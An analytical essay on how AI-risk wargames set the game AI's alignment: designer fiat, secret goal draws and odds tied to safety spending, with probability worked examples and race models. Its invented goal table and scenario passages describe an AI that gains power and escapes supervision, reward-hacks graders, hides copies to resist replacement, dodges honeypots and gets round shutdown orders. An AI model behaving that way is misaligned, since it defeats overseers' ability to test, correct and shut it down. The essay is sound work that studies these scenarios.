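A designer who decides that the AI is misaligned also decides much else about the scenario. RAND's participants were in effect asked what to do if agents had spread across the world within about a week, seized factories and refused to talk. Backup power systems and secure telephones are sensible precautions against that, but they would be nearly useless against the AI in "Optimal China", which won by persuasion. Preparing only for RAND's scenario therefore does not prepare a government for misaligned AI in general.

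A plan that is right when the AI is misaligned can do great damage when it isn't. RAND's participants worried about the social and economic effects of their emergency measures. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. An official judging a plan for a mass shutdown needs to know what happens if the AI is wrongly suspected, for example because a hostile state staged the attack to provoke the shutdown. RAND's undecided first turn raises part of this problem, but Contrary Research's timeline doesn't, because its AI really is to blame.

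Asking "what then?" also leaves out prevention. In some of RAND's exercises, teams worked backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it or reduced its effects. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed building shutdown switches into networked machines, but raised doubts about security, civil rights and whether so many companies would cooperate. These are useful opinions from well-placed people, but the attack had already happened in the story, so nobody could test whether the agents would get round the switches.

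Players may also forget that the AI's misalignment was only an assumption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large changes in the beliefs of Intelligence Rising's players, and thought that playing made transformative AI seem possible to people who might otherwise have found it too speculative. These were impressions from during and just after games, and the team was still working on a more rigorous study. If they are right, a game that opens with a scheming AI may leave players more convinced that AIs will scheme, even though the AI schemed only because the designer chose that. Explaining this to players afterwards would probably help.

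This defence does not apply to a facilitator who decides in the last ten minutes that the AI is unsafe. The players had no stated assumption to explore, so they will look for the cause in what they did. They might blame the treaty they failed to sign. Even if that is why the facilitator ruled the AI unsafe, the players have learned only what one person believes a failed treaty does to AI safety, and that person never had to write the belief down where players could dispute it.

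## How does a secret random draw work?

If a secret draw happens before the first turn, the players' later conduct can't affect the AI's true alignment. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's exercise. Its rules and goal table don't seem to be public, so the procedure below comes from three people who played in different sessions: Adler; a participant in "Optimal China"; and the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who described a November 2024 session in *AI 92 Behind the Curve*. All three report that chance picked the AI's goals.

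### From the table to the role

The designer writes the goal table before the session, and the AI player then rolls. Adler (2025) describes one such session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including players in the roles of US president and chief of staff, and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler's first instruction was to roll some dice.

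The number corresponds to an instruction in the table. Adler's was to put the AI's own preservation above what was right for humanity. The other players have to work out the AI's goal for themselves, which the American labs in "Optimal China" failed to do.

After that, the AI player follows the instruction for the rest of the session. In Adler's game, the dice set the AI's values but did not affect its capabilities, which grew from round to round at the pace *AI 2027* forecast.

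An instruction like Adler's tells the AI player to behave like an aligned AI most of the time. Suppose that in the first round the company asks for a better chip design. Nothing threatens the AI, so it helps honestly. In the next round, the company announces that a newer model will replace it. The AI then has a reason to hide a copy of itself, or to warn the president that the switch would give China the lead. But it may have nothing to resist if it considers a successor with its goals to be itself. The AI player has to decide whether it does, because the dice don't determine that.

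Somebody also has to decide the results of safety tests. If the company's staff question the AI, the AI player can lie in character. But if they use tools that read the model's internal workings, the result shouldn't depend on what the AI wants them to believe, so either the facilitator also has to know the roll or the AI player has to privately give the facilitator an honest answer. It isn't clear which the AI Futures Project does.

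The animal-welfare adaptation may have dropped the roll. Sentient Futures knew the original game, but its write-up of the adaptation mentions neither an AI player nor an alignment roll. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played the game in Warsaw in September 2025, with roles that included governments, AI labs, meat companies, funders and the media. After the second of four rounds, the players learned that American labs had built AGI.

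Even so, the AGI in the game seems to have been obedient. Vegan employees had gone on strike at a large AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. Once the company had AGI, it could replace them, and the US government ordered it to fire them. This makes sense only if the AGI does the work its owners want. Unless the write-up leaves out a roll, the AGI's obedience was simply assumed. That may have been a reasonable simplification for people testing their campaign strategies, but it excluded any story in which the AGI had plans of its own.

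### A small goal table

Here is an invented table for a ten-sided die. Its odds are for the arithmetic only and are not the AI Futures Project's.

| Roll | Chance | What the AI puts first | Instruction to the AI player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | The company's intentions (aligned) | Do what the company's staff would want if they knew what you know. Tell them bad news. |
| 2–5 | 40% | Its own survival | Help people sincerely unless helping puts your survival at risk. |
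| 6–8 | 30% | High scores | Do whatever your graders will rate highest. |
| 9–10 | 20% | Power | Gain computing power and escape supervision. Avoid discovery while you are weak. |

If the designer shows everyone the table but not the roll, the players start with an estimate of 10% that their AI is aligned, and can revise that estimate as they watch the AI. In 100 sessions that matched the odds exactly, 10 would have an aligned AI, 40 an AI that puts survival first, 30 an AI that wants high scores and 20 an AI that wants power.

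In each session, the company tests its AI with a honeypot. The aligned AIs don't take the bait, and neither do the survival AIs, since nothing threatens them. If half of the score-seeking AIs take it, but only a tenth of the power-seeking AIs do because most suspect a trap, then the AI passes in 83 sessions and is aligned in 10 of those. Passing therefore raises the chance that the AI is aligned from 10% to 12%.

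The company then orders the AI to shut down all its copies for a week. The aligned AIs comply, and so do the score-seekers, who expect a good grade for it. Suppose three quarters of the survival AIs and half of the power-seekers find a way round the order. The AI has now passed both tests in 44 sessions, and it is aligned in only 10 of them, or 23%.

The pass rates are guesses, as they would be in a real game. A facilitator can look them up in a prepared list, or the AI player can act out the test, in which case the result also depends on how well that person bluffs. Players who haven't seen the table will assume their own pass rates, so two teammates may interpret the same clean test differently without realising why.

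### Ten games, and no aligned AI

Each game plays out only one row of the table. If the AI has a 10% chance of being aligned in each game, the chance that it is misaligned in ten games in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The most likely result over ten games, at 39%, is exactly one game with an aligned AI, which is too few to learn how games usually go when the AI is aligned.

In a shorter series of four games, the number RAND held for the Robot Insurgency report in its *Infinite Potential* series, the chance of never meeting an aligned AI is 66%. It takes 29 games to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one. Even in 30 games with this table, the chance of meeting fewer than three is 41%. The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 games, but they aren't repetitions of one game because their starting points and governments have differed.

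This would matter less if readers remembered the odds. An organiser whose ten games all had misaligned AIs could truthfully report that humans lost control in nearly every game. Readers would probably think that showed how people manage powerful AI, when half of the explanation might be that the draw never produced an aligned AI.

Drawing more things by chance leaves more of the possible combinations unplayed. Mowshowitz thought his game depended heavily on when certain abilities appear, such as superhuman persuasion, and one of his readers liked the idea of rolling dice for such assumptions. Suppose a designer adds a one-in-three chance that the AI becomes a superb persuader early. An aligned AI with early persuasion then appears in one game out of 30 on average, so a series of ten games will probably not include it.

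The simplest remedy is to play more games. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes grim, a chatbot that a group called Sentinel uses to rehearse catastrophes. The paper's stated hope is that such tools will allow 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames. When a player acts, one language model lists possible results with a weight for each, the program uses the weights to pick one at random, and another model turns it into a story. If each game had a 10% chance of an aligned AI, the chance that none of 100 games included one would be about 1 in 38,000. But grim's participants played as themselves while software narrated the rest of the world, so a hundred such games would be weaker evidence than ten games played between people about how a president and a chief executive treat each other under pressure.

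### Dealing cards and fixing quotas

An organiser who can run only ten games can replace the die with a deck. For the table above, the deck would have ten cards: one aligned, four survival, three high scores and two power. The AI player in each session draws a card, which then stays out of the deck (drawing without replacement). After ten sessions, the aligned AI has appeared once and every other kind has appeared as often as its odds imply. Players in a single session notice no difference, because before any cards are drawn, each session still has a 10% chance of an aligned AI.

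People can use earlier draws to predict later ones, though. A facilitator who has seen nine misaligned AIs knows that the tenth is aligned, and may start describing it more warmly. Somebody who takes no part in the sessions should therefore keep the deck and hand over each card in a sealed envelope, and the organiser shouldn't reveal earlier results to people who will play again. A series that stops early also loses the guarantee, since after seven sessions there is a 30% chance that the aligned card is still in the deck.

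A larger deck makes the draw harder to predict but may not guarantee an aligned AI. If the organiser uses 20 cards, two of them aligned, and deals ten, the chance of no aligned AI is about 24%, compared with 35% for the die and zero for the small deck.

Even the small deck produces an aligned AI in just one game in ten. An organiser who wants to compare aligned and misaligned AIs can instead fix quotas, such as five games of each in a shuffled order. How often each type of AI appears then no longer reflects how likely anyone thinks it is.

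Suppose that four of the five aligned games end well, and one of the five misaligned games does. The total of five good endings in ten is useless as a forecast because the organiser chose the mix, but readers can weight the two rates by their own odds of alignment. A reader who thinks the AI has a 10% chance of being aligned gets a 26% chance of a good ending (10% of 80% plus 90% of 20%), and a reader who puts alignment at 50% gets 50%. Both figures are very rough, since there are only five games of each kind.

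Quotas work only if similar people meet both aligned and misaligned AIs. Smith and colleagues' groups ranged from mostly junior analysts to experienced officials. If the analysts had met an aligned AI and the officials a misaligned one, any difference in how the games ended could have come from either the AI or the players. An organiser with enough sessions can avoid this by giving some groups of each type an aligned AI and others a misaligned one.

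Deciding what to tell the players is harder. If the organiser announces that half the AIs are aligned, people will trust theirs more than they would at 10%, and may behave differently. If the organiser announces 10% while running 50%, the players have been misled, and those who have played several games will notice. Saying nothing avoids both problems but leaves the players to guess, and I expect most would base their guess on what they know about the designers. Adler's dice and the distribution in "Optimal China" are both consistent with a fresh draw each time, which avoids these complications but doesn't prevent unlucky draws.

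### What the draw gives the players

People who join one of these games often know what its designers believe. Anyone who has read *AI 2027* knows that Kokotajlo's team takes misalignment very seriously, so if the team simply chose the AI's goals, most players would correctly expect treachery. A random draw removes that certainty. How much this changes their behaviour depends on the odds, because a player who believes the draw has a 99% chance of producing a misaligned AI has little reason to treat it differently from one the designers chose to make misaligned.

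The draw also gives the AI player a goal that stays the same from round to round. Mowshowitz, who played a company, thought the AIs were the hardest part to play, and a written instruction can't supply a superintelligence's plans. But a player who could choose the AI's goals might pick the ones that make the best story, or change them mid-game when an opportunity came up. With a written instruction, the other players at least face a consistent character, and they can check after the game whether the AI player kept to it.

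If the AI might be aligned, players can also make the mistake of rejecting a trustworthy one. One lesson Mowshowitz drew from his session was that players have to avoid turning wins into losses, as well as rescue situations that are going badly. When everyone knows the AI is scheming, there is no trustworthy AI to reject, and players could come away believing that more suspicion is always safer.

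### One roll against four hours of play

Mowshowitz's session is also the best evidence against the draw. It took place at a conference in Berkeley, and the scenario had AI improving very quickly in 2026. He played OpenAI, acting as he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would. He lost a power struggle over a merged American AI project on another die roll, and then played Elon Musk. As Altman, he took the alignment staff's worries seriously and gave them what they insisted on, but went no further because he didn't think Altman would. The company tried to bring its concerns to the president, but that player was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. Near the end the players agreed on a pause, which he thought was too loose to work.

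The game ended well anyway. The opening roll had produced an AI that aimed at "true morality", which he compared to coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He believed a misaligned AI, which he considered far more likely, would have led to a bad ending one way or another and would presumably have prevented any pause strict enough to matter.

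That is one player's opinion, and nobody replayed the game with a different roll. He also says that things could still have gone wrong after the good roll. If he is right on both points, the players' decisions could matter only because the roll was good, and a bad roll would have led to the same ending whatever they chose. The group could easily have drawn the wrong lesson, since it neglected alignment and still did well, while a more careful group that rolled badly might have concluded that its care was pointless.

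A second group at the conference played the same scenario with someone else as the AIs. If each group made its own opening roll, a difference between the two endings might be due to the dice rather than the players.

One argument for the draw is that it may be realistic. If nobody knows how to make an AI share human values, careful people may fail and careless ones may get lucky, so a game that always rewarded care would be misleading. I find this persuasive for the AI that exists when play begins, because it has already been trained and no decision in the first round can change how that went. I find it much less persuasive for the models that players build later, perhaps after slowing down or moving thousands of staff to alignment work. If the opening roll also determines whether those models are misaligned, none of this effort can help, which is a strong assumption about alignment.

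A random draw still reflects the designer's opinions, because the designer sets the odds. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* lists the "distribution of alignment outcomes" among the things that are laborious to vary in existing wargames. Changing the odds takes a minute, so most of the labour is probably in running the game again. Few groups will do that, so the designer's original odds are likely to stay.

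Those odds can matter more than anything the players do. If 80% of aligned games and 20% of misaligned ones end well, as in the quota example, raising the chance of an aligned AI from 10% to 50% raises the share of good endings from 26% to 50%, even if every player behaves exactly as before. A random draw is also harder to object to than fiat, because players who watch someone roll a die are more inclined to blame the die than the designer. Publishing the table would reveal the designer's opinion behind the odds, but it would also show players how suspicious to be.

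## How do games make misalignment depend on spending on safety?

If a roll at the start of the game decides the AI's aims, players can't change them, even though the obvious response to a dangerous AI is to put money and people into making it safe. A game can make that response matter by tying the odds of alignment to safety investment. The designer then has to decide how much each extra unit of money or staff raises those odds. Few designers have published an answer, but ordinary game rules and one well-known economic model suggest four ways to do it.

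### A die for every researcher

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator settles actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game. In the version that Avin and colleagues described, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent it put on a research project. Game designers call this a dice pool.

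If one success is enough, a pool fails only when every die shows 4 or less, so the chance of success with n dice is 1 − (2/3)^n. That is 33% for one die, 56% for two, 70% for three and 91% for six.

Intelligence Rising uses these pools for actions and research, but its facilitators usually decide whether the final AI is safe by rolling a die, using their own judgment of the odds. In a hypothetical game that used a pool for alignment, each researcher a lab assigned to alignment would add a die, and the lab's AI would be aligned if any die succeeded. If each die had a one-in-three chance of success, the first researcher would cut the chance of misalignment by 33 percentage points and the sixth by only 4, and no number of researchers would cut it to zero.

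Suppose a lab has six researchers, and the ones it doesn't assign to alignment roll to build the AI. Assigning more of them to alignment leaves fewer to build it.

| Building | Alignment | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI | No AI yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| 1 | 5 | 29% | 4% | 67% |

The first and last rows give the lab the same chance of an aligned AI, but the first is about thirteen times as likely to produce a misaligned one. A lab with no competitors should prefer the last row, but a lab with a rival may not, because in the last row it will probably have built nothing, and the rival gets another turn. Avin and colleagues noticed that in almost all games, players kept putting all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved risky.

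Small changes to the pool make a big difference to the chance of success. If the designer decides that alignment is hard and requires two successes, one researcher has no chance of getting them, three have a 26% chance and six have a 65% chance.

A game can also make the timing of the spending matter. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams in Intelligence Rising tended to leave safety research to the end. With a simple pool that would be sensible, because a die bought on the last turn counts as much as one bought on the first, and by then the team knows whether it will need it. A designer who thinks alignment research takes years can limit each team to two safety dice per turn. A team that starts on the last turn then has at most a 56% chance of an aligned AI, while one that started two turns earlier can reach 91%.

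### A threshold

The Intelligence Rising slides warn players that everyone loses if someone develops a transformative technology with "insufficient safety measures". This implies that some amount would be enough. A threshold rule sets that amount at the alignment difficulty, so the AI is aligned if investment reaches it and misaligned otherwise.

If everybody knows that the difficulty is five, players have little left to decide. Teams that can spend five units will spend exactly five, and teams that can't will spend nothing or try to stop the others. So designers have a reason to make the difficulty uncertain, for instance by rolling a six-sided die. A team that has spent three units then succeeds if the die shows 3 or less, which happens half the time.

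*Press Your Luck 3 3* has a published rule of this kind. Its players develop computer programs with separate values for market, power and safety. Once a program has taken over the world, a player rolls a six-sided die, adds 3, and compares the total with the exponent of the program's safety value. If the total is higher, everybody loses. A program with an exponent of 3 always ends in disaster, one with 4 is safe one time in six, one with 6 is safe half the time, and only 9 guarantees a good ending.

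Adding 3 is quick but makes a large difference, because the first three steps of safety work then have no effect. Without the added 3, an exponent of 3 would have given the players an even chance of an aligned AI.

### A risk with every new model

In The Endgame, factions had no resources to spend. A lab could declare that it was releasing a new model, and the facilitator decided what happened. The designer who sketched the game's successor wanted to give factions computing power, talent, capital, factories and infrastructure. Each new model would bring its lab both income and risk. The AI players would mostly watch at first and gain powers as better models came into use, and the AI's real abilities would probably be kept private.

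The sketch gives no odds. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance that k models are all safe is 0.9^k. That is 73% for three models and 48% for seven, so a lab that takes a 10% risk with each model will more likely than not have caused a disaster by its seventh. If four labs each release seven models, the chance that all 28 are safe is 5%.

None of the five resources in the sketch is safety, but the game could easily let labs pay to lower the risk that each model is misaligned. Suppose a lab pays to halve this risk to 5%. The chance that seven models are all safe is then 70%. But if the lab feels safer and releases 14 models instead of seven, the chance falls back to 49%. Each extra model also earns capital for the next one. Players would probably describe this lab as careful, even though its spending has led to more models and left the overall risk about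 the same.

The designer also wanted diminishing returns, which would give a lab a reason to stop. Suppose a lab has earned 60 units of capital, and the next model would bring in 5 more but carry a 10% risk of a disaster that wipes out everything. That risk amounts to an average loss of 6 units, which is more than the 5 it would gain, so the lab should stop. But its rivals may continue, and if their models can also destroy its 60 units, stopping protects it only from its own mistakes.

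A very small risk may even make racing worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold, and a disaster would hit both. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. So a designer who lowers the risk per model to be kind to the players may remove their only reason to slow down.

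### Safety that costs speed

The other rules let a team buy safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a team instead gives up speed to be safer. The model wasn't written as a game for players, but it is simple enough to play with cards.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and only that team builds an AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

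Suppose a team with capability 0.9 faces a rival with 0.6. If both choose total safety, they score −0.1 and −0.4, and the stronger team builds a safe AI. But if the rival cuts its safety to 0.69, it scores −0.09 and wins, with a 31% chance of disaster. The stronger team can respond by cutting its own safety a little, and the rival can then cut its safety further.

How far the teams cut safety depends on what they want. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Skill decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small the teams are so close in skill that cutting safety decides it.

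Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium in three cases that differ in what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e, the gap between winning and a rival winning. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Once μ reaches en, every team chooses total safety.

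If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the least capable teams choose the least safety. With K = en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) when μ is below K, and K^n/((n + 1)μ^n) when μ is above K.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level Δ lower than the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up gets s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that much safety without being overtaken, or total safety if the gap is larger than e. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is above e, the formula also adds (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

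With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and so does a larger μ. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are rarely all weak.

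Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on the model's other numbers. Knowing everybody's is safer for the less hostile teams in the table, but if μ is 2 and two teams are completely hostile, the risk rises from 33% to 42% when they learn each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that trust, shared projects and mergers would help, and that restricting information could help too, though secrecy makes trust harder to build.

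To play this as a game, the facilitator deals each team a capability card from 0 to 100, and each team secretly writes down a safety level from 0 to 100. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins and rolls a hundred-sided die against its safety level. The designer chooses among the three cases by leaving the cards face down, letting each team look at its own, or turning them all face up.

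The same game would let players feel why agreements fail. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a team's expected payoff as its chance of winning times the average safety, plus its chance of losing times 1 − e times the average safety. For two completely hostile teams that know neither team's capability, with μ at 1, each team's payoff is 0.25. If both kept a promise of total safety, each would get 0.5. But if only one keeps it, the other does best by cutting its safety to about 82%, which raises its own payoff to 0.54 and lowers the honest team's to 0.33. The model has only one move, so the honest team can't punish this in a later round, as players in a four-hour game can.

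The model's payoff of 0 for everyone after a disaster is also a choice. As the windfall-clause paper points out, it implies that a disaster hurts all firms equally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), real people ran a repeated race in which risky actions sped up their progress but also built up a risk to themselves. The researchers set the maximum risk at a different level in each of three versions, to test whether unsafe choices came from people's taste for risk, the level of risk or their position in the race. As the title states, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. That fits the weak teams in Armstrong's second case. It also suggests that a facilitator who reads out the standings after every turn encourages whoever is last to skimp on safety. But the risk in the experiment was private, so the result is weak evidence about people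 whose accident would kill everybody.

In Armstrong's model, a team can make its AI safer only by going slower, so a richer team can't avoid the trade-off by hiring more people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* instead studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Dividing the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make disaster either more or less likely. A government player who gives the labs a large grant in the second round may therefore make them safer or mostly faster, depending on the game's formula.

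### One roll or one each

The formulas in all these rules leave out whether labs share one random draw for the difficulty of alignment or each get their own, so the designer has to decide. For example, two labs each invest three units in alignment. The designer rolls a six-sided die for the difficulty, and a lab succeeds if its investment is at least the roll. Each lab succeeds half the time, whether the designer rolls once for both labs (a shared draw) or once for each (separate draws).

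| | Both aligned | One aligned | Neither aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Shared draw | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Each lab has the same odds with a shared draw as with separate draws, but the choice matters a great deal for the world, and which is better depends on the ending. In Intelligence Rising any unsafe system ends the story badly, so the players need both labs to succeed, and a shared draw doubles their chance. If instead one aligned AI could protect everybody from a misaligned one, the players would survive 75% of the time with separate draws and 50% with a shared one.

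Separate and shared draws also differ when a lab learns before deployment that it has failed and can start over with another three units that don't add to the first three. With separate draws, each attempt has a new 50% chance of success, so three attempts bring the chance of success to 88%. With a shared draw, the failure means that the difficulty is 4, 5 or 6, and it doesn't change between attempts, so a lab that spends three units again will always fail. A new attempt succeeds with probability one third if the lab spends four units, two thirds if it spends five, and certainty if it spends six.

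A shared draw also makes one lab's result useful to the other. If a rival has failed with three units, nobody should deploy with three. If it has succeeded, three are enough for everybody. A sensible player would want to go second and would spend resources to see the rival's results. With separate draws, the rival's failure is just its own bad luck, so labs have much less reason to share safety research or spy on each other's.

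Most of the rules in these games imply separate draws, probably because that is how people normally use dice. Intelligence Rising's teams roll separately for the safety of their systems, and the risk-per-model rule calls for a new roll for each model. This assumes that whether an AI is aligned depends mostly on chance within one project. If the whole industry trains its models in roughly the same way, a flaw in the method could make all of them misaligned. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method is flawed and every model built with it is dangerous. The chance that seven models are all safe is then 90%, instead of the 48% that separate 10% risks would give, and players learn almost everything about the other models' safety from the first.

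The truth may well lie between one shared difficulty and a separate one for each lab, since labs face the same problem with different skill. A designer can roll one die for the difficulty and then a second die for each lab, which adds one to the lab's investment on a 5 or 6 and subtracts one on a 1 or 2. If two labs have each invested three units, each still succeeds half the time. Both fail about 43% of the time, compared with 50% when they share a single roll and 25% when they roll separately. The extra roll takes a few seconds, and players can usefully argue about how much the second die should change a lab's investment.

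### Two simulations

Game of AGI, a program by the GitHub user crizCraig, calculates the risk instead of playing it out. The user enters guesses for quantities such as spending on AI and on AGI safety, with an uncertainty for each, and the program repeatedly draws values from those guesses. If the lab that builds the AGI is honest, the program calculates the risk as (1 − d)(1 − r × v). Here d is the chance that AGI is safe without special effort, v is the chance that a fully funded effort would solve alignment in the remaining cases, and r is the share of the ideal safety budget that the world spends.

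The default settings put AI spending at $100 billion, safety spending at $10 million, and ideal safety spending at 1% of AI spending, so safety gets about a hundredth of the ideal. Raising it to the ideal lowers the risk only from about 5% to 3%, because the defaults also make AGI 95% likely to be safe by itself. If a user sets that likelihood to 10% and v to 80%, the risk falls from 90% with no safety spending to 18% with ideal spending. Spending more than the ideal does not lower the risk further.

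Only the ratio of safety spending to AI spending counts, so halving AI spending does as much good as doubling the safety budget. This is a neat way to let players slow down instead of spending more on safety, but it is odd if alignment takes a fixed amount of work to solve. A billion dollars of research would meet the ideal when the industry spends $100 billion and fall short when it spends $200 billion, even if the researchers had found the same things.

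The program also has cases where spending on safety makes no difference. Before it accounts for spending, it determines whether the people in control of the AGI are corrupt, and if they are, the risk is 1 − d. It treats corruption as certain when one organisation controls AGI and about 5% likely when two do, before adjusting for whistleblowers. More organisations therefore make the world safer in this program, which leaves out racing between them, but usually more dangerous in Armstrong's model, which leaves out corruption.

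In *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, from May 2026, language models play the AI companies that built them. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each get a budget of capital, computing power and influence, and each takes up to two actions a year. They can buy computing power, speed up construction, invest, build influence, publish narratives, weaken a competitor or lobby their government, but they can't fund alignment research.

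The simulation still gives each company a yearly alignment score, which a jury of three language models bases on the company's conduct, such as whether it communicated honestly or held back from grabbing computing power. The simulation doesn't specify whether any AI is actually aligned, so the score can't be right or wrong about that. In one scenario, the developers scheduled an alignment breakthrough in advance. The companies respond to it by becoming more open, but none of them can make it happen sooner.

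The developers also changed how much the alignment score counted towards a company's total. The models bought more computing power when it counted for less, and were more honest and restrained when it counted for more. This is weak evidence, from dozens of runs that each covered three years, but people would probably react similarly to a scoring rule. A game can get players to care about safety by rewarding it in the score, but their conduct then shows little about whether real companies would care.

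### What each formula teaches

The formulas differ most for teams that can't spend much. This table gives the chance of an aligned AI for zero to six units of investment. The Game of AGI row assumes that the AI has a 10% chance of being safe by default and that full funding (four units) works 80% of the time.

| Rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty on one die | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
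| Dice pool, one success | 0% | 33% | 56% | 70% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Dice pool, two successes | 0% | 0% | 11% | 26% | 41% | 54% | 65% |
| Difficulty on one die plus 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Game of AGI | 10% | 28% | 46% | 64% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

If one success is enough, a team with two units should spend them on safety, because they give it a better than even chance. If the difficulty is a die plus 3, the same two units are wasted on safety, and the team should put them into a treaty or into sabotaging its rivals. Players who don't know the formula have to guess which rule applies, and after a few turns they will mistake what they have learned about the game for something true of AI.

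When the difficulty is one die, anyone who spends six units is safe, so a disaster must be the fault of somebody who was stingy or in a hurry. Players who have only met this rule could reasonably conclude that governments need to do little more than fund the labs properly. From the one-success pool, players learn that a little effort helps a lot and that some risk always remains, which makes small safety budgets look better than they may be. From the die plus 3, they learn that token efforts are worthless, which could push them towards a joint project large enough to matter or persuade them that nothing they can afford will help.

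crizCraig thought that the real relationship between spending and safety was probably S-shaped, with less and less benefit at the high end and "who knows what" at the low end. The program uses a straight line up to the ideal budget anyway, as a simplification. The two-success pool is the nearest of these rules to an S, and it costs the facilitator no extra time.

None of these curves ever goes down, although spending on safety can do harm. A lower risk per model may tempt a lab to build more models, as in the successor to The Endgame. If AI systems do much of the research, as in *AI 2027*, some of the money for alignment research pays for work by an AI that may be misaligned. A designer could include this by giving a lab whose current AI is secretly misaligned one fewer safety die each time it uses that AI for research. The lab would think it was buying safety, because only the facilitator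 would keep track of the lost dice.

Letting safety research improve the odds that AI is aligned can also give players a reason to race. In the Intelligence Rising session that ended with China's victory, the American and Chinese teams had agreed to hold back capabilities research, but the Alphabet player went for AGI anyway. The player explained that Alphabet had the most AI talent and had done the most safety research, so if anyone was going to build AGI, it had better be Alphabet. The player on the American side recalled that Alphabet thought the final roll was reasonably likely to go well because it had done so much safety research. If the odds had been fixed from the start, Alphabet could not have used its safety research to argue for building AGI.

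A designer who doesn't know which curve is right can use more than one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* calculates separately for easy, medium and hard alignment, and finds that plans that do well in many different cases call for spending at a higher rate. One limitation it lists is the assumption that diminishing returns stay the same over time, which would be wrong if, say, better AI made later research more productive. A designer can build uncertainty about the curve into a game by putting two formulas in sealed envelopes and opening one at the end. If the envelopes hold the one-success pool and the die plus 3, and each is equally likely, two units give a 28% chance of alignment, four give 48% and six give 71%. The fifth and sixth units together add 23 percentage points, while the third and fourth add 20, so a team that stops at four because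 it thinks it has done enough gives up the larger gain.

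## Where do the odds come from, and what do they assume about alignment?

Sealed envelopes let a designer avoid choosing between two formulas, but someone still has to decide that each envelope is equally likely. Every rule except fiat depends on a similar decision. A goal table needs odds for each entry, a threshold needs a range of possible difficulties, and a facilitator with a ten-sided die has to choose which results count as safe. Designers can base these decisions on published opinions about alignment, on how existing AI systems behave, or on what they want players to practise.

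### Opinions on how hard alignment is

Some researchers think ordinary training is nearly enough to align an AI. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control because developers can inspect and adjust every number inside it, which nobody can do to a person's brain. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1%. In a game built on their view, almost every die roll gives an aligned AI, and extra spending on safety hardly matters.

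Others expect real problems but also time to fix them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice AI systems going wrong well before a catastrophe, and presumably wouldn't go on building systems that kept failing. A designer who agrees might make the early models in a game quite likely to be misaligned, and make later models less likely to be misaligned each time a team catches one.

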